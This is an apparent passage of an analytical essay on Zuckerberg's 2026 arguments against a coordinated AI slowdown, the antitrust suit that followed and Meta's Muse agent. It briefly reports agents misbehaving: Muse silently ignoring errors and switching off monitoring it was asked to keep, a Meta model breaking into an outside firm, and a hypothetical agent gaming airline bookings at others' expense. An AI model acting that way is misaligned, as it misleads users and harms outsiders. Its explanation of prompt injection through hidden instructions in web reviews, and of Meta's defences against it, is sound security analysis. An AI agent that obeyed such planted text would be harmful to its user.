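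Zuckerberg comes closest to their worry in the most original part of the essay, on recursive self-improvement. He says that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to the process will fall behind. But a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same hardware, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. Heath described Zuckerberg's solution as a proposal to outbuild the race rather than stop it. Meta, other labs and cloud companies would build enough computing capacity to keep up while people direct the "significant majority" of the world's AI.

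Zuckerberg's own figure makes this difficult. If self-improving systems used 5 percent of the world's computing power and got 100 times as much out of each unit, they would have 500 units of intelligence against 95 for everyone else. People would keep more than half only if the self-improving systems used less than about 1 percent of the hardware. The plan could still work if labs quickly passed the efficiency gains on to the AI that people use, but Zuckerberg doesn't discuss this. More data centers alone would not help, because the ratio matters rather than the total.

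He does say that all labs should watch such a system's objectives closely and, at any sign of harmful behavior, "coordinate and adjust appropriately". Less than six weeks later, he told Stern that AI companies didn't need industrywide coordination to avoid disaster. The two statements can be reconciled, because in August he was talking about responding to a specific warning sign. But labs that hadn't already agreed on what counts as a warning sign, or on how to check each other's claims, would have to do so during an emergency.

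### Jobs and the charge against the pessimists

Zuckerberg argues that many people will lose their jobs and struggle to find others if AI automates work faster than people gain new abilities, but that employment could grow if personal AI makes people more capable first. He expects smaller companies but more of them, and new occupations such as designers of imaginary worlds and "personal biologists" who put together individual treatments.

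His best argument here is about opportunity cost. He reasons that computing power will always be limited, so it makes sense to use it where it is most valuable. If AI can invent extraordinary new things, using it to replace an accountant would be a waste. This is a respectable economic argument, but it shows only that some work will remain for people, not that the work will pay well. It also weakens as computing becomes more efficient. With the hundredfold improvement he imagines elsewhere in the essay, a company might have enough computing power to pursue the inventions and replace the accountant too.

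He also cites "recent statistics" suggesting that people's abilities may keep up with automation, but doesn't identify them. Pixel Envy looked for such statistics and found conflicting evidence. A Stanford research note based on payroll data found falling employment in entry-level jobs that AI can easily automate, while a PwC report based on job advertisements found rising employment and wages in jobs exposed to AI. The PwC report fits his claim better, though job advertisements don't always lead to hires.

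Zuckerberg then criticizes his competitors. He writes that he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, "would rush to build that future". This is a fair question, and an uncomfortable one for any executive who warns about AI while trying to build it first. Coxon asked a harsher version of it when he left Anthropic.

However, it is partly out of date. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an abundance of jobs* (2026) identified Amodei and Altman as the people he was answering, but said they had "once made" their predictions. Osmonbekov reported that both had softened them by July. Altman said he was delighted to have been wrong about entry-level jobs, and Amodei now thought that automating parts of a job might expand the work people do. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a cynic may doubt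 their sincerity. Also, not everyone who worries about AI is rushing. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government for a framework to slow development, and Platformer noted that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among them.

Zuckerberg also gives the usual answer to his own question. He says a lab that stays out of recursive self-improvement "will inherently fall behind", and that this could leave someone else with overwhelming power. A frightened competitor can reason the same way, that if others will build the technology regardless, it is better to be among the leaders and try to make it safe. Coxon rejected that reasoning, but Zuckerberg can't easily say he doesn't understand it, because he relies on it himself.

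### Whether fear of AI concentrates power

Zuckerberg also objects to the belief that only "an extreme concentration of power" can protect people from AI. He thinks the worst outcome would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even if they give responsible-sounding reasons.

This argument has some merit. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave selected cyber defenders access to powerful models before the public, so fear of misuse did leave a few organizations with abilities that others lacked. But OpenAI also paused some of its own internal work with its next model, Astra, until it had better security. According to Transformer, Altman said the company was working to make Astra generally available and didn't want to reserve powerful models for "a chosen few". In that case, caution delayed public access and also limited the lab's own use of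 the model.

Fear of AI doesn't have to lead to concentration. A government can require every company to pass the same safety tests without handing AI to one of them, just as it licenses many drug makers. Such rules may favor large companies that can afford to comply, which is a good reason to write them carefully. Many people who fear AI also fear its concentration. Platformer pointed out that Amodei's January essay covered both losing control of AI and an autocrat seizing power over it. Zuckerberg is right to reject a single all-powerful superintelligence, but he doesn't name anyone who wants one.

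### What he asks of government

The essay isn't a case against all government involvement. Zuckerberg proposes that:

- Frontier labs lend engineers to the government to secure critical infrastructure.
- They share intermediate checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that is still in training, so that officials can start looking for dangers before release.
- The United States keep its export controls on advanced chips and build data centers and power plants faster.
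- It loosen restrictions on training data, and leave people free to use foreign open models.
- It protect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Sharing checkpoints is a good idea, and it could reveal problems earlier than a review just before launch. But it fits poorly with his worry about tyranny, because the state would get the newest models before citizens do. He argues that the government needs these models to enforce the law and protect security, and that the public would get them without meaningful delay.

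He opposes almost any delay, warning that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign competitors get ahead. But he says that if American labs extend their lead by more than a few months, taking longer to reduce new risks may lead to safer solutions. Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. The two disagree about how large the lead is and who should decide whether to use it to slow down, which is a narrower dispute than one between optimism and AI doom.

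Newton thought the list closely matched Meta's commercial interests. Faster construction would help its data center business, looser rules on training data would help it against creators who are suing, and distillation would let it learn from stronger competitors. Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But distillation makes a lead hard to keep, so it is strange for him to support it if a two-month lead over China is as valuable as he says.

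### Meta's own power

Zuckerberg says that most other labs build AI for institutions such as companies and governments, and that if Meta leads, the balance of power will favor individuals. Some of the strongest supporters of widely shared AI doubted this. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, agreed with the goal but thought that agents running on Meta's infrastructure and under its licenses would distribute access rather than power. He compared the arrangement to "home ownership in a company town", according to Shimabukuro (2026), an editor who compiled the day's reactions with help from an AI. Brandtzaeg called it an "illusion of decentralization", because the companies that own the infrastructure still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost.

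Zuckerberg offers Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, as an example of one that benefits its community. He says local teachers received $50,000 bonuses this year from the increased tax revenue. That is true, but Pixel Envy explained that the bonuses come from an old rule reserving part of the local sales tax for educators, and that they will fall sharply when construction ends. Platformer, drawing on the *New York Times*, added that the deal involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and up to $10 billion in tax breaks, and that officials held no public meeting before they announced it.

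Zuckerberg gives three answers to the charge that Meta would hold too much power, including a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see what people tell their agents. This would be valuable if Meta builds it, but Meta would still control how the agents behave. The essay never mentions advertising, which Pixel Envy noted provides virtually all of Meta's income.

Open models are a better answer, because someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't need Meta's permission to keep using it. On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and promised to release the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open source, but that he wanted as much competition as possible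 and thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones. Zuckerberg also promised to open only "some" models, so Meta can still keep its most capable ones to itself, which he calls most dangerous when other labs do it.

His last answer is that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He writes that he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them, and he encourages other labs to do the same. Few chief executives volunteer for this kind of oversight, and it could matter if the directors are willing to use their power. But Heath pointed out that Zuckerberg's shares let him effectively choose the board, so directors who blocked a release he badly wanted could lose their seats.

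## The September 15 post against a coordinated slowdown

Zuckerberg first answered Amodei in a post on X, three days after Amodei published his plan. In just over 300 words, Zuckerberg (2026) linked to his August essay and made a narrower argument, which he repeated to Stern and again in October. He argued that AI companies already have strong reasons to make their models safe, so each can choose its own speed. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safe training.

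He didn't name Anthropic or any other company, as ABC News noted, but most readers probably knew whom he meant. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* that Silicon Valley figures close to the White House endorsed the post. Musk, who had backed Amodei on September 12, replied "cool", according to *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). It isn't clear whether or how Musk reconciled the two positions.

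### What he claimed

Zuckerberg argued that labs have a natural incentive to align their models because people won't want agents that "are misaligned with them" and don't do what they ask. He then addressed the debate about slowing capabilities until alignment catches up. He argued that trust and alignment are becoming the most important capabilities that distinguish one agent from another, and that any lab that neglects alignment "will fall behind."

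Zuckerberg's claim that agents will compete on alignment contradicts the view behind the proposed slowdown. Amodei thinks of capability and alignment as separate, with capability advancing faster. If Zuckerberg is right, competition should speed up alignment. This is partly true, because an agent that keeps misreading its instructions is no use for booking a trip, however clever it is, and a company that fixes the problem will win customers.

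But Zuckerberg was writing about alignment "with them", the people using the agent. That covers only part of what worries Amodei, whose imagined botnet would mostly hurt people who never chose to use its agents. In his August essay, Zuckerberg also wrote that a lab would fall behind if it stayed out of recursive self-improvement. Both claims can be true, but a lab with limited researchers and chips would then have to divide them between alignment and self-improvement. He gave no reason to expect labs to put alignment first when the two conflict.

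In his one sentence on liability, he wrote that labs face "significant liability if their models cause harm" and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. He cited no law or court case.

He is right that each lab can act alone, and nobody had disputed it. No law forces a company to train a bigger model or release one by a certain date. Amodei had complained about what happens to a company that slows down while its rivals don't.

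Zuckerberg offered Meta as an example. It delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and he wrote that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." This only partly works as a criticism of Anthropic, which had already committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone. Delaying a consumer product is also different from what Amodei wanted, which was for the most capable models in the world to improve more slowly.

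Zuckerberg came closest to agreeing with Amodei on evaluators. He called hiring independent evaluators and advisers industry best practice, wrote that Meta Superintelligence Labs already does so "in several areas", and wanted a larger and more diverse group of them. Kitson read the last remark as a tacit criticism of Anthropic, which critics accuse of favoring evaluators with close links to the company. The request is reasonable in any case, because a handful of small organizations can't closely watch every frontier lab. But a company that hires evaluators in several areas also decides which areas they don't see, whereas Amodei's embedded evaluators would see much more.

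Finally, Zuckerberg wrote that labs should commit "the significant majority" of their computing power to serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement. He added that Meta had made this commitment and that other labs could too. ABC News summarized this as a call for companies to build safe models instead of self-improving ones. That goes further than his proposal, which would still let companies use their remaining computing power to work on self-improvement.

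The computing power left for self-improvement could still be large. Suppose a company has 100 units and uses 70 to serve people, leaving 30 for self-improvement. If it triples its data centers and keeps the same split, it has 90 units for self-improvement, nearly as much as its original total. The promise therefore restrains a fast-growing company much less than it appears to. In a critique of the August essay, Tech Policy Press objected that the technology companies would also decide how to divide the computing power. Outsiders would have trouble checking the split without the kind of access Amodei proposed.

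### Amodei and Huang at Dreamforce

On the day of the post, Amodei and Huang both spoke at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. They appeared separately, Amodei first and Huang later.

Amodei compared AI companies to carmakers and argued that when one company has a safety incident, the others should examine their own operations. "It's very tempting to attack your competitor", he said in remarks quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, but he thought it more responsible for a company to assume that its own record was imperfect too. His approach was generous toward OpenAI, whose agents had caused the summer's incidents.

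He also argued that slowing down would sacrifice less than people think. He said companies are using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value, which would leave them room to gain even if AI stopped improving altogether. The figure is a guess, but the point is plausible, because businesses take years to reorganize around a new technology. That unused value doesn't help an individual lab very much, though, because customers who use a tenth of what its model can do may still switch to a better one.

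Huang thought companies didn't have to choose between speed and safety and "could definitely have both at the same time." He wanted no new laws or regulations, and 澎湃新闻 reported that he regarded AI safety as an engineering problem rather than a legal one. Companies can sometimes have both, because better tests find dangerous flaws and also make a product more reliable. But a company that spends a month testing a finished model loses a month of sales, and good engineering doesn't prevent that loss.

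Altman, who heads one of the leading labs, spoke the same day and conceded more than either of them. He said that safety and monitoring should come before new capabilities in frontier development, but according to 澎湃新闻, he granted that people had reason to worry that competition would stop companies from putting them first. He therefore doubted the incentives Zuckerberg was relying on.

### An illustration with two labs

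A simple example from game theory, with made-up numbers, shows where the disagreement lies. Two labs each decide whether to go slowly or race. If both go slowly, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and take bigger risks without gaining on each other. If only one races, it gets 4 by winning customers and staff from the other, which gets 1.

The table gives lab A's results. Lab B faces the same choice.

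| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3 | 1 |
| A races | 4 | 2 |
| A races and pays a penalty | 4 − c | 2 − c |

Leaving aside the last row for now, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 1. B reasons the same way, so both race and each ends up with 2 when they could both have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is reckless or greedy and both sincerely wish they were going slowly.

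Some people at the labs describe their situation in much this way. In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit described in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

Now suppose that racing carries a penalty, c, from lost customers or lawsuits. If the other lab goes slowly, racing brings 4 − c and going slowly brings 3. If the other lab races, racing brings 2 − c and going slowly brings 1. When c is greater than 1, each lab does better by going slowly whatever the other does, so the labs don't need an agreement or trust in each other.

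This is a fair reconstruction of Zuckerberg's argument, which is that customers and courts already make c large enough. If he is right, a coordinated slowdown is unnecessary, because the treaty Amodei is asking for would make companies do what they would choose to do anyway.

But if c is only 0.5, both labs still race, and each ends up with 1.5. A penalty that is too small takes money from the labs without changing what they do. Zuckerberg therefore has to show that the incentive is larger than the gain from racing, not just that it exists, and he didn't try to show this in the post.

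The size of c depends on how much of the harm falls on the lab that causes it. Suppose that racing does 10 units of harm to the world. If more than a tenth of that harm falls on the lab, c is greater than 1 and the lab slows down. If only a twentieth does, c is 0.5 and the lab races, gaining 1 for itself while doing 9.5 units of harm to everyone else. Economists call the harm to others an externality. The usual remedy is to make the company pay for it, and in that sense Zuckerberg is right to bring up liability.

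This remedy is limited because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a lab is worth 50 in the same units, and racing carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do 5,000 in harm to the world. The expected harm is 50, far more than the gain of 1. But the lab can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is 1 percent of 50, or 0.5. That is less than the gain, so it races. This would happen even if courts were perfect and made the lab pay everything it had. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate accidents, but no insurer could pay for the catastrophes Coxon fears.

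Executives also act on the penalty they expect, which may differ from the actual one. An executive who thinks that talk of catastrophe is mostly rhetoric will put the chance of one well below 1 percent, so the threat of liability will hardly affect his decisions. Zuckerberg's optimism depends partly on this safeguard, which is weaker when executives are optimistic about the danger.

Because labs face this choice repeatedly, they also have another option. Each can go slowly as long as the others do, and speed up if one cheats. This works only if they can see what the others are doing, which is one of the better arguments for embedded evaluators.

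Labs that slow down together still have to worry about any lab that doesn't join them, and Meta was the most obvious candidate. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, thought Zuckerberg was trying to keep Meta from being held back while it caught up with its competitors. That would explain why he didn't want to join a slowdown, but not why he would want to talk his rivals out of one, since Meta would gain the most if they slowed and it didn't. He did tell them they could slow down whenever they liked, and he didn't ask them to speed up.

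### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

Customers can be very good at punishing a company, but they have to notice that something went wrong, know which product was responsible, care about it, and have an alternative. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, its user will meet all these conditions by the time they reach the airport. The company will probably hear about it within hours, and a competitor will gladly take the business.

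Harm to outsiders often fails the first three. Suppose the agent finds its owner a cheap seat by making hundreds of false reservations and cancelling them when the airline lowers its price. Other passengers pay more or miss the flight, but they don't know why. The owner sees only a bargain and might recommend the agent to a friend. The market rewards the harmful behavior, and a company that prevented it could lose customers to a less scrupulous competitor.

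Victims who were never the company's customers, such as the outside firm that one of Meta's models broke into, also can't punish the company by leaving.

Amodei's comparison with carmakers helps show how the same companies, selling to the same buyers, can have a good incentive to prevent one kind of harm and a poor incentive to prevent another. Car buyers will pay extra for airbags, which protect their own families. Few of them would have paid for a catalytic converter, which mostly protects other people's lungs. Carmakers fitted converters widely only after American emissions rules in the 1970s made it hard to sell a car without one.

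Zuckerberg has some answers to this. Many AI customers are businesses, and a bank doesn't want its agent breaking into a competitor's computers, if only because the bank could be sued as well. A public scandal can drive away customers who were not personally affected. A lab that behaves badly may also lose researchers, as Anthropic lost Coxon. But these pressures all work better when somebody finds out what happened, and best after the first serious incident. For harm to strangers, Zuckerberg's case depends mostly on the courts.

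### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta had recently shown how well that can work. In August, it agreed to pay some $18 billion to settle with the states over harm to young users. According to Reuters, the states alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to be addictive to those users and had misled consumers about the risks. Meta also agreed to introduce a daily usage limit for teenagers, strengthen its age checks, and give parents and guardians more tools. The settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true, but its size suggests that Meta didn't expect to defeat them easily.

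This supports Zuckerberg in one respect. Liability cost Meta, one of the most powerful companies in the world, a great deal of money and forced it to change its products. Its lawyers are unlikely to ignore the next product that might hurt teenagers.

However, the settlement came very late. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, accuses Zuckerberg of having spent the 2010s addicting teenagers to his platforms with little apparent thought for the consequences. If so, even the latest conduct from that decade was more than six and a half years old when Meta settled, and the earliest was well over ten. Secrecy explains only part of the delay. The *Wall Street Journal* published Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls in September 2021, almost five years before the settlement.

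A delayed penalty also deters less. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a penalty seven years away counts for about half as much today. In the two-lab example, a penalty of 1.5 would shrink to about 0.77, and a lab that would have gone slowly under an immediate penalty would race. The executives who made the decision may also have left before the penalty takes effect, though Zuckerberg is unlikely to have.

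AI companies might not have seven years. Amodei feared that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear within 6 to 12 months of his essay. If he is even roughly right, lawyers would still be arguing over documents from the first accident when a much worse one became possible.

The amount is also less of a threat to Meta than it sounds. It is about an eighth of Meta's maximum planned capital investment for 2026, or six or seven weeks of spending. It would hurt a smaller lab much more, but it was Meta's chief executive who offered liability as a safeguard.

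The case also weakens the argument about customers, because the teenagers allegedly harmed were Meta's own users. If the states were right, the feature that hurt them also kept them coming back, and their heavy use earned Meta more from advertisers. Customers don't abandon a product because it is hard to put down. Somebody could likewise build an agent that does everything its user asks and is still bad for the user.

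The settlement shows how long a large company can keep operating a product that state governments consider harmful before it has to pay. The law may work faster for AI, because the cause of a hack is easier to trace than the cause of a teenager's depression. American law also protects social networks from much of the liability for what their users post, and an AI company may find it harder to use that defense when its own agent did the damage.

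### The antitrust suit against the slowdown

On September 18, three days after the post, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini challenged the idea of a coordinated slowdown in court. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in federal court in Northern California, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

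The plaintiffs are suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. They argue that agreeing to improve products more slowly amounts to agreeing to limit output. They want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times their proven losses.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), whereas most such cases rely on secret meetings or leaked emails. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as acceptances. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. They also allege that Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, which would make his endorsement more than a statement of support. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with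 Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei's essay had said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead regardless. This seems hard on Amodei, who was asking for permission. Permission also looks unlikely to come soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a recent hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

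The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives saying they like the same essay may not amount to one. The July working group is probably more useful to them than the posts, if it discussed the pace of development at all. A group that only compared methods of testing models would be much easier to defend.

They also have to show that they lost something. Nobody raised their subscription prices, so they argue that they are paying the same for a product that is improving more slowly than it should. Levine reported that they concede the effect hasn't reached any product yet, because the alleged agreement is new and models take months to develop. Calculating damages would require estimating how good a model would have been if a company had built it faster.

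As of October 3, all four companies had received the complaint and none had responded, with responses due on October 14 and 15. The court set the first case conference for December 23. No judge had certified a class or ruled on the merits. In a different case about AI subscriptions, a federal judge in California dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim against Microsoft, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The claim was that Microsoft forced OpenAI to use its cloud computing, so the dismissal is little indication of how this case will end.

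Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, noticed that Zuckerberg's reasons for staying out of a coordinated slowdown closely match the plaintiffs' argument. Both Zuckerberg and the plaintiffs trust competition to give customers better products and distrust rivals who agree to compete less. Neither Meta nor Microsoft had publicly accepted the proposal, and neither is a defendant. Whatever Zuckerberg intended, his advice that each lab should slow down by itself has a legal advantage, because the Sherman Act punishes agreements and a company that independently decides to delay a model hasn't made one.

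The two-lab example helps explain why antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The same numbers could describe two shops deciding whether to cut prices. Both would earn more if they kept prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other, and the law stops them from agreeing not to because customers benefit from the lower prices. So AI companies' preference for slowing down together doesn't show that the public should let them. The case for an exception depends on the harm that an AI race does to outsiders, which a price war between shops doesn't cause.

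The plaintiffs don't deny that harm. Stan noted that they never call the companies' safety concerns fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sounds more alarmed than Amodei. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. His clients also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs and Zuckerberg both oppose a private pact, but Rowley fears what the companies will do if left to themselves, while Zuckerberg mostly trusts them to get it right.

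Zuckerberg's post might even help the defendants. The plaintiffs measure a subscription's value partly by how fast the models improve. If trust and alignment are becoming the most important capabilities, as he wrote, then a company that spends six months making its model more trustworthy has improved what its customers most want.

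## Muse, the consumer agent at the center of the keynote

Zuckerberg uses Muse as his example when he argues that AI companies can police themselves. Meta launched the agent in the United States on September 8, 2026, about five months after first postponing the release. People use it through an app, a website or WhatsApp, and message it much as they would a friend. It can order groceries or call customer service for them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), which also found experts worried about privacy.

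OpenClaw, an open-source agent that OpenAI now owns, already did much of what Muse does for technically minded users. Nat Friedman, who works on AI at Meta, wrote that his team built Muse from scratch but took heavy inspiration from OpenClaw, and that he had bought hundreds of Mac minis so that colleagues could try such agents. In *Muse's mission*, the software developer Reece (2026) credits Meta mainly with the packaging. He points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also gives users a computer in the cloud, but that hardly anyone knows about it.

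### How Muse would book a table

Suppose Ana asks Muse to book dinner for four on Friday and invite her friends. She connects her calendar and email so Muse can check when she is free. She decides how much access to give, and can let Muse read her email but not send any. Muse also remembers details from earlier conversations. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dinner party for which the agent recalls the friends' dietary restrictions, so Ana wouldn't have to repeat that one of her friends is vegetarian.

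Meta has connected Muse to some outside services and to Meta's own apps, and Muse can write new connections to services that let other software connect to them. If a restaurant doesn't allow this, for example, Muse opens a browser and fills in the form on the restaurant's website.

It does this on a virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer, in Meta's cloud. Every user's agent has its own machine, so Ana's agent can't get into anyone else's. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the machine as two isolated areas. Muse works in one, along with Ana's files and the programs it runs for her. Meta keeps the security software and her passwords in the other. Gaining full administrator rights in Muse's area wouldn't give an attacker those rights in the other.

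Meta separates the two because Muse constantly reads text written by strangers. A review on the restaurant's page could contain hidden instructions telling any AI agent to forward its user's email. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, and can confuse them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* conceded that Muse Spark, the model family that powered Muse at launch, was susceptible to the attack, as many competing models are. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, writes that his team therefore assumed the agent might be under attack and tried to limit the damage. Separate models inspect the main model's inputs and outputs.

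Muse logs in to a booking site with Ana's password without seeing it. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) explains that the real credential is added to the request only as it leaves the virtual machine. A hostile page therefore can't trick Muse into revealing the password, but it might still trick Muse into doing something harmful after logging in.

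Suppose every table on Friday is taken. A chatbot would report this and stop, but Muse can keep looking after Ana closes the app, because her virtual machine stays on and can run scheduled tasks, which programmers call crons. A cron could start the agent every half hour to check for cancellations, and Muse would message Ana when it found one. Scheduled tasks also let an agent act without a new request, for example by suggesting a menu.

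Muse hasn't always worked. A Meta employee asked it to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly, according to a post seen by Katie Paul of Reuters. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without telling the employee, and sometimes switched off the monitoring for no apparent reason.

A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel runs on the same machine but separately from Muse, and Muse can't override it. Sentinel can allow a request, block it, or ask Ana.

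Muse also has to check with Ana before sensitive actions. Meta's examples are sending an email and making a purchase, so she would see the invitation before her friends did and would have to approve a deposit. It is less clear that she would have to confirm a free reservation, even though some restaurants charge for no-shows. If she pays, she can use Link, a Stripe payment service that creates a single-use card number and hides her real one. She can also review a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

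### Where the design is weakest

Meta had published its own test for such systems ten months before the launch. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, an agent working unsupervised should have no more than two of these abilities:

- reading material that an attacker might have written
- getting at private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside world.

Booking Ana's dinner takes all three, because Muse reads a stranger's website, looks at her calendar and sends a reservation. Under Meta's own rule, a person or another reliable check therefore has to supervise it, which is why so much depends on Sentinel and Ana.

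Ana is not a very reliable check. If Muse asks her to approve 40 things a week and nearly all of them are fine, she will probably stop reading them and approve one that isn't. If Meta has Muse ask less often, Sentinel has to make more of the decisions alone. No setting avoids both problems, but Meta can reduce them by making Sentinel better at picking out the requests that deserve her attention.

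Small error rates also add up. If 2.5 million users each had an agent that took ten actions a day, and one action in a million caused serious harm, there would be 25 serious mistakes a day. With a billion users, there would be 10,000. These rates are invented, but Zuckerberg wants billions of people to use Muse, and a product that is safe enough for an enthusiast may not be safe enough at that scale.

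None of these safeguards protects Ana's data from Meta. SiliconANGLE noted that the company is asking for access to far more information about people than it gets from Facebook and Instagram. Meta promised a version for later in 2026 that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta couldn't get in. This implies that Meta can get in until then. The company says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, but it trains its models on those conversations unless the user opts out.

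### What the keynote added, and how Muse will make money

At Connect, Meta added live voice and video to Muse, gave each agent its own email address and announced new retail partners. In November, *AI on your wrist?* (Diaz, 2026) reported that Meta had since brought Muse to the Apple Watch and other watches. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes the new models in the series that Meta has released since Connect.

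With its own email address, Muse can now correspond with a restaurant or a plumber without going through its owner's inbox. But anyone who learns the address can also send text straight to the agent and attempt prompt injection, which makes Sentinel even more important.

Some retailers don't want Muse, and Amazon has refused to give it access. Amazon earns a great deal from showing ads to shoppers, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product doesn't look at those ads. Some companies' shares also fell after Muse arrived, presumably because investors feared that agents would come between them and their customers. Those falls show only what investors expect, and they could easily be wrong about a product that is a few weeks old.

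A company that doesn't build a way for agents to connect may still not keep Muse out. In *Population Two Arrives*, Gosschalk asked Muse to book a flight with United Airlines, which had built no such connection. Muse told him so, offered to log in through its browser instead, and booked the flight. Gosschalk runs Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, so he profits if businesses find this alarming, but his test is still a fair illustration. To keep Muse out, a company has to detect and block it, which is difficult when Muse logs in with a real customer's password.

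Muse has no ads. Heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), but Wang expected the free version to be enough for the vast majority of users. In the keynote, Zuckerberg said Muse would make its users money and that Meta expects to profit over time by "taking a small fee from transactions."

Zuckerberg gave no rate for the fee in that passage. If it were 1 percent, a user would have to spend $2,000 a month through Muse to earn Meta as much as the cheaper subscription does. Meta therefore needs people to trust Muse with a large part of their spending, which supports his argument that the company has a commercial reason to be careful.

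Reece welcomed the fee as a big change, because a company that makes its money from advertising wants people to keep scrolling. But the fee also creates a conflict of interest. Meta would earn a fee when Muse finds Ana a new coat, but nothing when it tells her that her old one is good enough. If the rate varied between shops, Meta would also have a reason to steer her toward the ones that pay more. Human agents on commission have the same conflict, and customers accept it partly because they know about it.

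### How many people use it

Zuckerberg claims "millions" of users for Muse. The Information had reported over 500,000 for the first week, but the two figures are probably consistent, because Muse grew quickly in its second week. By September 21, two days before the keynote, people had downloaded the app 2.5 million times in 13 days, according to a Sensor Tower estimate that Columbus cited.

The sources also count different things. ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a summary of a *WIRED* review, gives more than 900,000 downloads for that same first week. Many people who download an app open it only once, and others use Muse through WhatsApp or the website without downloading anything. "Millions" is fair if it includes everyone who has tried Muse. Saying that millions rely on it every week would be a much stronger claim, which download counts can't establish.

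Either way, this is a good start for an app that asks for so much access, and distrust of Meta clearly didn't stop everyone from trying it. But 2.5 million downloads is tiny for Meta, about one for every 1,400 people in the potential audience of 3.6 billion.

### What the months of delay were for

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that the company delayed Muse in April to make it more secure. He said the extra work had allowed it to "hit the minimum bar" for release. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* reported that the requirements also included privacy and the model's performance. This fits Zuckerberg's remark to Stern that Meta waited because it wanted a better product.

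There is decent evidence that much of the time did go into security. Sheasha writes that most of the project's effort went into making Muse operate more safely. He admits that when he and his colleagues first let an agent run unattended with access to their inboxes and calendars, it "didn't always work out as planned." Meta had its own staff use Muse, had testers attack it, and paid outside researchers through a private program to find flaws. On launch day it opened the program to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. Rewards that large suggest Meta doesn't expect such flaws to be easy to find.

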